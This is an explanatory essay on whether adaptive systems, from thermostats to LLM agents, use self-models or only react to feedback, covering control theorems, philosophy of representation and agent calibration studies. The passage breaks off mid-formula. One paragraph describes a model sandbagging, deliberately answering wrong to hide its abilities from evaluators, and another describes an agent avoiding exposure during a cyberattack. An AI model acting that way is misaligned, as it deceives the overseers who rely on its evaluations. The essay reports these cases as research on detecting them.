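# How to tell whether an AI system adapts through a model of itself or only reacts to feedback

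## How does reacting to errors differ from modelling oneself?

An adaptive system, such as a thermostat, autopilot, animal or artificial intelligence (AI) agent, changes its behaviour as its circumstances change. Some systems adjust their behaviour in response to an error signal, a measure of how far the outcome was from the target. Others choose what to do using a self-model, a representation of their own abilities, reliability or likely behaviour. Control engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour have all studied this difference, usually under different names. The difference is hard to see from outside because a system that only reacts can perform as well as one that models itself, at least while conditions stay the same.

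### The feedback loop

A thermostat is the standard example of control by feedback. If the target is 20 °C and the sensor measures 18 °C, the error signal is 2 degrees. The controller, the part that chooses actions, then switches on the boiler. The boiler and the room it heats are the plant, the engineering term for whatever the controller governs. The warmer room changes the next measurement and therefore the error, which changes what the controller does next. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines feedback by this circularity: two systems influence each other so strongly that one has to analyse them as a whole.

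A controller of this kind doesn't need information about why the room got cold. It responds the same way to an open window and a frosty night because both produce the same error. It doesn't need to calculate, either. In the centrifugal governor, which regulated steam engines from the 1780s, two spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, and a linkage closes the throttle.

The drawback of feedback control is that it can act only after a deviation appears, because the controller uses the deviation to choose its action, as the reference site Principia Cybernetica Web explains. Designers partly offset this by building in some anticipation. Åström and Murray note that a good thermostat turns the heater off slightly before the error changes sign, because heat takes time to spread and sensors take time to respond.

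The thermostat's anticipation already depends on how the plant, the system it controls, behaves, and there are theorems about whether good control always requires a model of the plant. But the thermostat anticipates only the behaviour of the boiler and the room. If a worn relay made it drop one command in five, the room would run cold and the thermostat would keep calling for heat, with nothing inside it representing its own unreliability.

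### Feedback that changes the rule

The thermostat always follows the same rule, heating when the temperature is below the target and stopping when it is above. Other controllers use feedback to change their rule. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article, describes these controllers as having two levels. The lower level runs a control policy, which maps inputs to outputs, and the upper level selects that policy. The upper level can identify the state of the environment and look up a suitable policy, or it can measure how well its present and past policies have performed and use the results to choose the next one.

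The article illustrates the value of measured performance with a tracking task, in which a controller must follow a moving signal. If an experimenter secretly reverses the sign of the input, a simple servomechanism pushes in the wrong direction, increases the error and begins to oscillate. A human operator reverses their response in less than half a second.

A system that revises its own rule based on its own performance isn't necessarily modelling itself. First, whether a controller counts as revising its rule depends on how the observer describes it. *Adaptive Control Theory* points out that even the simple servomechanism counts as adaptive if one treats each fixed output voltage as a separate policy, because the device then "selects" a new policy whenever its input changes. Second, a system needs very little internal structure to revise its rule, as learning from reward shows.

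In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its future choices. One common method keeps a running value *V* for each action and updates it after each reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

The term in brackets is an error signal, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward its record predicted. The step size *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes the record. The error here changes a stored value that will guide later choices, whereas a thermostat's error changes its current output. The reward scores only the action the agent took, so the agent has to try other actions to find out which are better. Methods that choose actions using stored values like *V* are model-free, while methods that choose by predicting the outcomes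 of actions are model-based.

A system is reactive, as the term is used here, if its behaviour changes in response to error or reward without using any representation of its own performance. Reactive systems can therefore still learn, sometimes very well.

### Models of the world and models of oneself

An internal model is a structure inside a system that represents something else and is used to predict it. Most internal models in engineering and AI represent the environment. A chess program that works out its opponent's possible replies has a model of the game, but it may have no estimate of how often it blunders in endgames. Likewise, a coding agent may accurately predict what a command will do to a database but have no estimate of how often it picks the right command.

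*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that use large language models (programs trained on text) to operate software tools, lists facts about the world, available tools and actions, and the self-model separately among the things an agent should represent. The self-model covers the agent's capabilities, its uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. The proposal rates the self-model in current agents as "fragmentary".

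The separation is useful but imperfect. The inventory lists a tool's reliability under tools, yet an agent's chance of finishing a job depends on its tools as much as on its skill. A sensible way to sort these cases is by what the prediction is about. "This test suite gives a false pass one time in ten" is about the environment, while "I will finish this task seven times in ten" is about the agent, even if it is partly based on facts about the test suite.

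### Three agents that behave alike

A small invented example makes the difference exact. A software agent receives tasks, each with a label such as "database". It may attempt the task, which earns 10 points if it succeeds and costs 10 if it fails, or it may ask a person for help, which earns 2 points for certain. If *p* is its chance of success, attempting is worth on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

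points. This exceeds 2 when *p* is greater than 0.6, so the agent should attempt a task if it succeeds at such tasks more than 60% of the time, and otherwise ask.

Three agents face this choice, and on "database" tasks each of them succeeds 70% of the time.

| Agent | What it stores | What it finds for "database" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One learned value per task label for attempting | 4 points, against 2 for asking | Attempt |
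| B | Its success rate for each label | 0.7, against a threshold of 0.6 | Attempt |
| C | A model of its skills and tools | 0.7, worked out from the model | Attempt |

Agent A learns by the update rule above. Its value of 4 is the average payoff of its past attempts. Someone who knew the scoring could work backwards from 4 to a success rate of 0.7, but Agent A never does this and only compares its values with one another. Agent B stores the success rate itself, which is about the smallest possible self-model. Agent C stores no figure for the label. It might estimate that it writes a correct query with probability 0.875 and that its migration tool works with probability 0.8, treat the two as independent, and multiply them to get 0.7.

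While the labels and the payoffs stay fixed, no record of the three agents' choices, however long, will tell them apart. Suppose that A and B both use a step size of 0.1 and then fail twice in a row. Agent A's value drops from 4 to 2.6 and then to 1.34, while agent B's success rate drops from 0.7 to 0.63 and then to 0.567. Both start asking for help after the second failure, because A's value is now below its threshold of 2 and B's rate is below its threshold of 0.6. They switch together because, under these payoffs, A's value always equals 20 times B's rate minus 10, and every update preserves that relation. Agent C can make the same choices too, if each failure lowers its skill estimates by the right amount.

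*To model or not to model* (Andrew, 1967) compared self-improving controllers that contain an explicit model of their environment with ones that do not, and showed that the two may be mathematically equivalent. Andrew's result concerns models of the environment, but the arithmetic of Agents A and B suggests that the same may be true of self-models. To find out whether a system contains a self-model, an investigator has to change the payoffs, the tasks, the information available, or the system's own parts.

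### Four tests

Researchers have made changes of each of these kinds, and their methods suggest four tests.

- Counterfactual use: the system consults a representation of its own performance to evaluate actions or conditions that are not occurring.
- Self-prediction: the system forecasts its own behaviour or success before the fact, and does so better than an observer with the same inputs and records.
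- Transfer: the system's adaptive behaviour carries over at once to situations where it has had no feedback.
- Separability: an experimenter can change or remove the self-model and leave the basic skill or control rule intact, and can also do the reverse.

All four concern function, meaning what information a system holds about itself and how that information affects what it does. They imply nothing about consciousness. Agent B's small table of success rates gives no reason to suppose that Agent B is conscious. When people check their own competence, they often feel confidence or doubt. Words like "self-model" and "self-knowledge" can suggest that a system has such feelings too, but it could pass every test without them.

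### Why the difference matters

An agent that learns only from outcomes has to fail at a kind of task before it can learn to decline it. In the example, each of these failures loses 10 points. When the failure is deleting a customer database, even one may be unacceptable. An agent that represents its own weakness with some tool can decline a job that needs the tool before it has ever failed at one. But this ability can also make an agent more dangerous to other people. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives the case of an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed step can expose the attacker. An agent that can foresee its failures can avoid such steps.

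Barkan and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the choice Agents A, B and C face. They offered language models a series of nine contracts to write code. Accepting a contract earned a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, declining earned nothing, and the researchers picked the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success and could see the results of its earlier contracts. The models chose roughly as a rational agent would given their estimates, but every model's estimates were too high. Some models, notably Claude Sonnet versions and GPT-4.5, earned much more as the series went on, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. We would also expect a system that only reacts to losses to become more cautious about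 all contracts, so the rise in profit is weak evidence of an improving self-model.

Overestimates of this size can make a self-model worse than none. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 demanding software tasks to agents built on three leading models of the time, and had other agents built on the same models estimate the chances of success. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but the estimates made before work began averaged 99%. With the payoffs of the running example, an agent relying on that figure would attempt every task, expecting to gain an average of 9.8 points per task but actually losing 5.6. An agent with no self-model that always asked for help would earn 2 points per task. The other two models overestimated less. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on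 average, against a true rate of 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 put it at 61%, against 27%.

A system can also make a sound estimate of its own limits and not act on it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, tests whether coding agents ask for help when a task has missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In some failures, the agent was highly confident in a wrong belief and detected no gap in its information. In others, it detected a great deal of uncertainty but kept making errors, so it had some information about its own limits but did not use it to control its behaviour.

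Training with reward can improve a model's estimates of its own chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model play text-based household games and state, at every step, how confident it was of eventually finishing the task. In addition to its reward for the task, the model received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for each statement, where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model got no worse at the games.

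Even the simplest feedback can therefore produce an estimate of an agent's own success, and how a system acquired a representation does not settle what the representation is or how the system uses it. Hathidara's further analysis shows why both questions remain open for the trained agent. From the first step, the agent's confidence distinguished the tasks it would fail from those it would solve, but it was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Much of what the agent had learned was therefore which tasks are hard for it, and an observer who had kept its scores might also have learned that.

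## Does good control already require an internal model?

If good control always required an internal model, the contrast between reacting and modelling would be much less sharp than it appears from the three agents. A thermostat that kept a room at 20 °C would contain a model of the room just because it worked well. A system that manages its own performance well might then have to contain a self-model for the same reason. Since 1970, control theorists and AI researchers have proved several theorems to the effect that good control requires a model. The theorems differ in what they assume about the controller, and even more in what they count as a model.

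### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result on this question is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that modelling was compulsory, though engineers regarded it as one option among several. The theorem has three variables: *S* is the state of the regulated system, *R* is the regulator's action, and *Z* is the outcome that *S* and *R* produce together.

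For example, suppose a room has a left heater and a right heater. *S* is the weather, which is mild on half the days and cold on the other half. *R* is the choice of heater, and *Z* is the temperature of the room. On mild days the room stays at 20 °C with both heaters off, and on cold days either heater brings it to 20 °C.

Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probability of each action in each state. They call it optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

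*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Entropy measures how much the outcome varies. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely. According to the theorem, the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because each state of the system has a matching action.

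The first step of the proof is to show that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in the same state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that the right heater warms the room to 22 °C, and that the regulator tosses a coin to choose between the heaters on cold days. The room is then at 20 °C on 75% of days and at 22 °C on 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Using the left heater more often makes the probabilities of the two temperatures more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator wasn't optimal. The same argument works for any two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

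We can therefore simplify an optimal regulator without making it worse. For each state, we keep one action and drop the others, which would have had the same result. The regulator is then a function from states to actions.

This proof does not support the paper's title. If both heaters warm the room to exactly 20 °C, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them on cold days is optimal, yet its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and set these aside as "unnecessarily complex". But the only complexity here is that the action is still random once the state is known. Thobani points out in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a designer might find it harder to remove this randomness than to leave it in.

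A more serious problem is that being a function of the state is a very weak standard for a model, because the function can be constant. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's position. But the angle carries no information about where the hole is. The standard also fails to separate Agents A, B and C, because all three respond to the label "database" with the same action. Low entropy also does not guarantee good results, since a regulator that holds the room at a steady 5 °C scores as well as one that holds it at 20 °C.

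Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause, which is closer to the contrast between reacting and anticipating. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if an experimenter blows icy air at the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold before the blood cools. Only a regulator that responds to the cause can, in principle, reduce the variation to zero. But a response to a cause may be only a reflex, so the example doesn't show that the cow predicts anything.

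### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. For example, a car on cruise control needs extra throttle to hold its speed up a long, steady hill. But once the speed is right the error is zero, and a controller that used only the current error would remove the extra throttle. Engineers therefore add an integrator, which adds up past errors. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and keeps the throttle open. A constant total works because the slope is constant. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same rhythm.

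The original principle covered linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Thobani examines a more general version that Wonham published in 2018. It divides the world into a controller, a plant and an exosystem, which is the source of disturbances, such as the hill. It makes four assumptions:

- Internal stability: the state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant.
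- Detectability: while regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states is enough to work out the state in which the exosystem started.
- Perfect regulation: the whole system settles into a set of good states, at least in the long run.
- Error feedback: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.

These assumptions imply that different states of the exosystem always correspond to different states of the controller (the mapping is injective). While regulation is perfect, the controller runs on its own, without an error signal, yet its states still change in step with those of the exosystem. In this sense it contains a model of the exosystem. The result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, because a controller stuck in one state, like the fixed putter, cannot change in step with the exosystem.

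But as Thobani notes, the proof already assumes the controller's independence and the existence of a mapping, so it adds only that the mapping is injective. The assumption about error feedback also applies only when the error is exactly zero, whereas many real controllers keep correcting small errors indefinitely.

### A bicycle spring and a rock on the beach

Thobani's main objection is that the conclusion also holds for things that contain no model. One example is a bicycle with front suspension on bumpy ground. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is the ground's height and the next change in height. The plant is the frame, and regulation is perfect while the bicycle is level. The controller is the suspension spring, and its state is its length and the change in its length.

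Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each height corresponds to a different spring length. Thobani also supposes that each change in height is half the previous one, until a change falls below 0.1 and the ground becomes flat. For example, a change of 0.8 is followed by changes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and then 0. On flat ground the force on the spring stops changing, so the error signal is zero. All four assumptions hold, and the spring qualifies as an internal model of the ground.

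But nothing in the bicycle uses the spring's length to predict a bump. The length matches the height of the ground only because the ground is pressing on the spring at that moment, and nobody could run the spring offline to predict the ground ahead.

A defender of the principle could strengthen its conditions by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. This would exclude the spring. Thobani replies that researchers who cite the principle as proof that brains need models have not checked whether brains meet this stricter condition. Thobani also argues that a rock on a beach would still meet it.

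A wave reaches the beach every hour, and high waves alternate with low ones. If the wave at hour 0 is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which makes it a clock. After hour 0 the waves have no effect on the rock, but its location and its clock together always correspond to the current wave:

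| Location of the rock | Even hours | Odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | High wave | Low wave |
| Seabed | Low wave | High wave |

We can therefore sort the rock's states into two groups, one for each wave height. The grouped states evolve on their own and stay synchronized with the waves, so the rock meets the standard for an internal model even though it controls nothing. The same construction works for any system that contains a clock and a lasting trace of how the exosystem started.

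Thobani argues that a person using the rock to predict the waves would, in general, need an infinitely long list of clock states, because the states in each group may have nothing in common except the wave they go with. This part of the argument is weak for the rock itself, since anyone who could read the hour from the radiation would only need to know whether it was odd or even. But Thobani's central point still holds, because the rock does nothing with the correspondence.

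Thobani concludes that mappings between systems are too easy to find, and that a genuine model must supply predictions that an agent uses to succeed at a task. The spring and the rock both fail this test. The cruise control's integrator is a harder case, because its stored value guides the throttle even when the error is zero. One could call that value a prediction that the slope will continue, or just a leftover from past errors. Deciding between these descriptions requires an account of what it means for a system to use a representation.

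### Beliefs that an observer assigns

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that every good regulator has a model instead of defining "model" more strictly. In their framework, the observer helps supply the model. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

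A simplified thermostat shows how the theorem works. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree a minute with the boiler on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the boiler on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and leaves it as it is at 20 °C. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and the "off" state as a belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C.

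Virgo and colleagues call this assignment of beliefs to states an interpretation map, and they require the beliefs to change as a reasoner's would. Suppose the thermostat is on, with the belief "19 or 20". After a minute of heating, a reasoner would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, only 21 remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes 21. This belief is less precise than the reasoner's, but the definition allows an agent to forget information.

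According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that change consistently in this way and always imply that it is meeting its goal. The theorem requires none of the special assumptions of the internal model principle. But the observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set of good combinations to use, and different choices produce different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues stress that these choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but the model still depends on the observer as much as on the agent.

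The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the theorem lets us assign it only one unchanging belief, that the world is in one of the good states. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each discovery. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model. Their theorem also can't be used to separate reactive systems from model-based ones, since it applies to both. One could instead measure how much the assigned beliefs depend on the agent's state, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer such a measure.

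### What competence at many goals requires

All these results concern a controller with one fixed task. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about agents that can pursue many different goals. They do not consider the good regulator theorem real evidence of modelling, because the regulator may do the same thing in every state. They define a world model more specifically, as an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

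Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to observe the state fully and to get from any state to any other. Its choices must not be random. Finally, the agent must be competent. For every goal that consists of up to *n* steps in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can recover each probability with an error of at most

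√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a probability of 0.8 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent (*δ* = 0) and at most 0.08 for one that does only half as well as the best agent (*δ* = 0.5). An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

To extract the model, the investigator offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a software tool works with probability 0.8 and the agent will run it 100 times. One goal is for the tool to work at most *r* times, and the other is for it to work more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal. When *r* is small, a perfect agent chooses "more than *r*". As the investigator raises *r*, the agent switches at 80, the median number of successes, from which the investigator can infer the probability of 0.8. An imperfect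 agent may switch somewhat earlier or later, which is why the error depends on *δ*.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

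The requirement of long goals is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the next step without its behavior revealing anything about the size of the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. The results therefore don't imply that a thermostat, which pursues one target and reacts to the current temperature, has an internal model.

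*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. Beyond that limit the method fails, because an agent could toss a coin whenever it chooses between two goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that can't fully observe the state, but the goals it uses refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent would not always need to know the hidden world.

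The theorem establishes that the agent contains information about its environment, but not how the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent plans with its world model. The theorem would also apply to an agent that used a huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history. Whoever filled in the table would have needed information about the environment, but the agent would only look up entries.

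### From the environment to the agent itself

None of these theorems is about self-models. Conant and Ashby relate the regulator to the system it regulates, and the internal model principle relates the controller to the source of disturbances. Virgo and colleagues allow for agents that regulate themselves, as an animal regulates its body temperature, but the model is still of the environment. Richens and colleagues recover the probability that an action has a certain effect, not the probability that the agent will choose the right action.

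Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer, much as Agents A, B and C can attempt a task or ask for help. If the repair is a fixed series of steps, a model of the machine is enough to work out the robot's chance of success. But if the repair also depends on how well the robot diagnoses faults, the robot needs some information about itself as well.

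*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that to do well on average at a set of predictions, an agent must represent the distinctions those predictions test. The results don't require it to represent any others. Whether they imply a self-model therefore depends on what the agent has to predict. If it never has to predict its own success, its competence is no evidence of a self-model.

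*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about an agent that reaches the same observed state in two environments that call for different actions, without being told which environment it is in. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the agent must reach that state with different memory contents in each environment. The theorem requires that every nearly optimal agent has some chance of reaching the shared state, and that the actions that are clearly best there in one environment are all clearly worse in the other. Environments that respond differently to the agent's actions don't necessarily meet the second condition, because one action might still work well in both. A hidden fault in the agent's own motor could create the required conflict between actions, for instance if a robot could climb a ramp with a sound motor but would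 fall with a faulty one. To do nearly as well as possible with and without the fault, the robot would then have to carry some trace of its own condition in memory.

But a trace of this kind can be very simple. After its two failures, Agent A has a lower value for "database" tasks and begins to ask for help. Its memory now differs from that of an agent that has kept succeeding, even though Agent A does not represent its own success rate.

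Nayebi's results suggest a way to learn more from such an agent's choices. A single bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the agent treats it as more likely than not. But if the investigator has the agent choose between the event and a series of lotteries with different odds, the point at which it switches shows the probability implied by its choices. The investigator could do the same with Agents A and B by varying the payment for asking for help and telling them each new offer. Before the two failures, both agents would attempt "database" tasks when the offer was below 4 points and ask for help when it was above. Since attempting is worth 20*p* − 10 points on average, the investigator could calculate a success rate of 0.7 for either agent. Agent B stores and consults that number, but Agent A has only a value of 4 points, so extracting a success rate from an agent's choices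 does not show that the agent has a self-model.

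## When does a system use a description of itself?

Many systems, like Agent A, contain information about their own performance that only an outsider extracts. Suppose a software agent adds a line to a log file whenever one of its tests fails, so that the file's length tracks how badly the agent is doing. If nothing in the agent reads the file, only an engineer can use that information. If a clean-up program deletes the file when it reaches a gigabyte, the length affects what happens, but only because the file takes up disk space. A state can therefore carry information about performance, and even change behaviour, without any part of the system using it as information about performance.

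### The job of a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who says a physical state represents something must explain how the state serves as a representation in that system. The state must have content, meaning that it is about something, and the content must matter to how the system uses the state. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. Ramsey thinks philosophers have given most of their attention to a separate problem, which is explaining how a state gets its content.

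Ramsey mainly objects to treating "receptors" as representations. A receptor is a state that responds reliably to some condition and then causes other things to happen, and neuroscientists often say that it represents whatever sets it off. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, recounts Ramsey's counterexample of the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections although nobody would say that its job is to represent them. Ramsey regards receptors as relay switches. On this view, cause and effect explain everything they do, and calling them representations adds nothing.

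Ramsey argues that parts of a working model do meet the challenge. He compares two imaginary driverless cars on an S-shaped track. In one car, a rod turns the steering wheel the other way when it is pushed inward. In the other, a rudder moves along a groove shaped like the track, and the front wheels turn to match the rudder. The groove stands in for the track. If someone straightened the track, the first car's rod would stop getting pushed, while the second car would keep steering around bends that no longer existed.

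Some philosophers think Ramsey's demand is too strict. *Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor account but adds the condition that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. For software, that would make the answer depend on how an observer chooses to see the program. Ramsey's demand is more useful here, because on the looser view even the length of the log file might count as a self-model.

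The stricter demand also makes Agent B's self-model look less secure. If an engineer has fixed the threshold for attempting a task, Agent B's success rate just switches a choice when it crosses a threshold, as Agent A's value does, and "success rate" is only the engineer's label. But if Agent B also used the number to warn customers that three jobs in ten will fail and to set aside time for repairs, it would be hard to explain why the number suited all three purposes without mentioning that it is a success rate.

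Ward counts a state that directs action as a representation only if it can contribute to the same outcome through different behaviours. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is a mere trigger, because it can produce its result in only one way. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that brings about grasping meets the test, because it can produce a grasp through different finger movements, depending on the object and the position of the hand. The centrifugal governor fails because the angle of its arms can move the throttle only through one linkage. A thermostat's error signal seems to fail for the same reason.

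Ward admits that the test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. If a heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from one beating 90 times a minute, then even the heart has several ways to circulate blood. One could decide which behaviours are different based on the purposes of the explanation, or count two behaviours as different only if another part of the system treats them differently. Ward sees difficulties with both replies, so the line between a trigger and a representation may not be sharp.

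### Being wrong about oneself

A representation can be wrong. According to Ward, many philosophers therefore count something as a representation only if it can occur when the thing it represents is absent.

Suppose a fault makes the scoring program award 10 points for every attempt, whatever the result. Agent A's value climbs from 4 towards 10, which is correct because each attempt now earns 10 points. If Agent B counts every award as a success, its estimate of its own success rate climbs from 0.7 towards 1, which is wrong because it still fails three tasks in ten. The two numbers keep the same mathematical relation throughout, but only Agent B's is wrong.

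Agent B's number may be an accurate record of awards, but the agent can still misuse it as a success rate. It does so if it tells customers that a database job is certain to succeed, and some of those customers will end up with a broken database.

Barkan and colleagues offered a series of coding contracts to language models, including GPT 4.1, which acted on a false self-estimate. It overestimated its chances of success, and its estimates barely changed despite its failures. It kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate throughout, and its average profit stayed near zero.

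Barkan and colleagues also point out that a false self-estimate could expose a model that was hiding its abilities. For example, suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 test questions but predicts that it can solve 90. To look weaker than it is, it might aim for a score of 45 by picking 50 questions at random that it tries to answer correctly and getting the others wrong on purpose. It would then score about 30 instead of 45, and evaluators may notice the gap.

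### Programs that read their own state

Computer scientists took up a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they designed programming languages in which a program could inspect and change how it was running. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) presented one such language, a dialect of Lisp called 3-LISP. Smith argued that a system needs three things to reason about itself: an account of itself, a connection between that account and what the system is doing, and a vantage point from which to examine itself. Without the connection, the account is useless because the system doesn't recognise that it applies to itself.

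The system's description of itself must also reflect what it is doing and affect what it does next. Smith gives the example of someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general self-description doesn't help, because the canoeist needs to know what they were doing when the canoe capsized. Their conclusions must then change how they paddle.

3-LISP does this with an infinite tower of interpreters, which are programs that carry out the instructions of other programs. The first interpreter runs the user's program, the second runs the first, and so on. Smith shows how to build this tower with finite means. A program can at any moment call a procedure that runs one level up, where the program's current variables and remaining work are available as data. The procedure can inspect and change this data, then let the program continue. For example, it can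 discard the remaining work after an error and resume from an earlier point.

In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Maes defines a reflective system as one that contains structures representing aspects of itself. These structures are causally connected to what they represent, so a change in either produces a corresponding change in the other. Maes gives the example of a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, its stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. Maes concludes that a reflective system always has an accurate representation of itself.

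Languages like 3-LISP achieve this accuracy because the description of the interpreter that a program can inspect is also the interpreter that runs it, so no second copy can fall out of date. This fits badly with the philosophers' requirement that a representation can be wrong. One might say that such a program has access to its own workings and doesn't need to represent them. Maes also discusses a design in which the self-representation consists of statements about the system, for example that a computation must finish within a certain time. The interpreter must then find a way to make the statements true, and it may fail. Maes left open how far anyone could build such systems.

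Even a perfect connection between a system and its description of itself guarantees accuracy only about the system's own state. Maes's later review, *Computational reflection*, describes a rule from MYCIN, an early medical expert system. If the program has not determined whether anything interferes with a patient's bleeding, the rule concludes that nothing does. The program applies this rule only after its ordinary rules have failed to settle the matter. The conclusion about the patient can be false even when the rule's premise accurately describes the program.

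A success rate has the same weakness, because success depends on the world as well as on the program. Maes lists performance statistics among the examples of reflective computation. A program can accurately record that it completed 70 of its last 100 jobs, but if someone then replaces a tool it relies on, that rate may be a very poor forecast of how it will do on the next 100. The later review reports that Smith came to reserve the word "reflection" for systems that represent themselves in relation to the world, and that nobody had yet built one.

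### Learning a model of oneself

Engineers of large computer systems later made learning part of the definition. *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015) comes from a Dagstuhl seminar that Samuel Kounev and three colleagues organised. It defines self-aware computing systems as ones that continually learn models of themselves and their environment, reason with those models, and act on the results in pursuit of higher-level goals, which may also change.

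The organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar on self-aware computing describe a loop in which a system uses measurements to update its models, predicts problems, searches for a remedy and applies it. The models matter most during the search, when the system proposes a change, such as adding servers, predicts its effects and tries another proposal if the prediction is unsatisfactory. Kounev's slides for the seminar, *Dagstuhl Seminar "Self-Aware Computing"*, show part of such a model for a data centre. It includes a formula for the processing a job requires, given the size of its records, so the system can estimate the job's load before running it.

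These models have no guarantee like the one Maes describes. A formula fitted to last month's jobs may be wrong about today's, and the system can correct it only after collecting new measurements. But a learned model can describe things that no program can read from its own memory, such as how the system will perform under a heavier load.

Researchers in this field accept less as a self-model than Ramsey does. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, count a smartphone's internal record of moisture in its charging port as a trivial self-model. If the record only blocks charging, Ramsey would presumably call it a relay switch. Their next example is a phone that learns how its battery usually charges and adjusts this model as the battery ages. This model has a better claim to being a self-model. Some computer scientists also think use matters. Lewis reports in *Self-aware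 Computing Systems* that the AI researcher Michael Cox thinks self-awareness requires using information about oneself to modify one's goals, including goals about what information to collect next.

### Blind and reflexive change

A system may change a great deal about itself without using any self-model. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sets out a framework that separates how deep a change goes from whether a self-representation helps to cause it. The framework describes a change as

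*R*′ = *M*(*R*, *N*, *W*)

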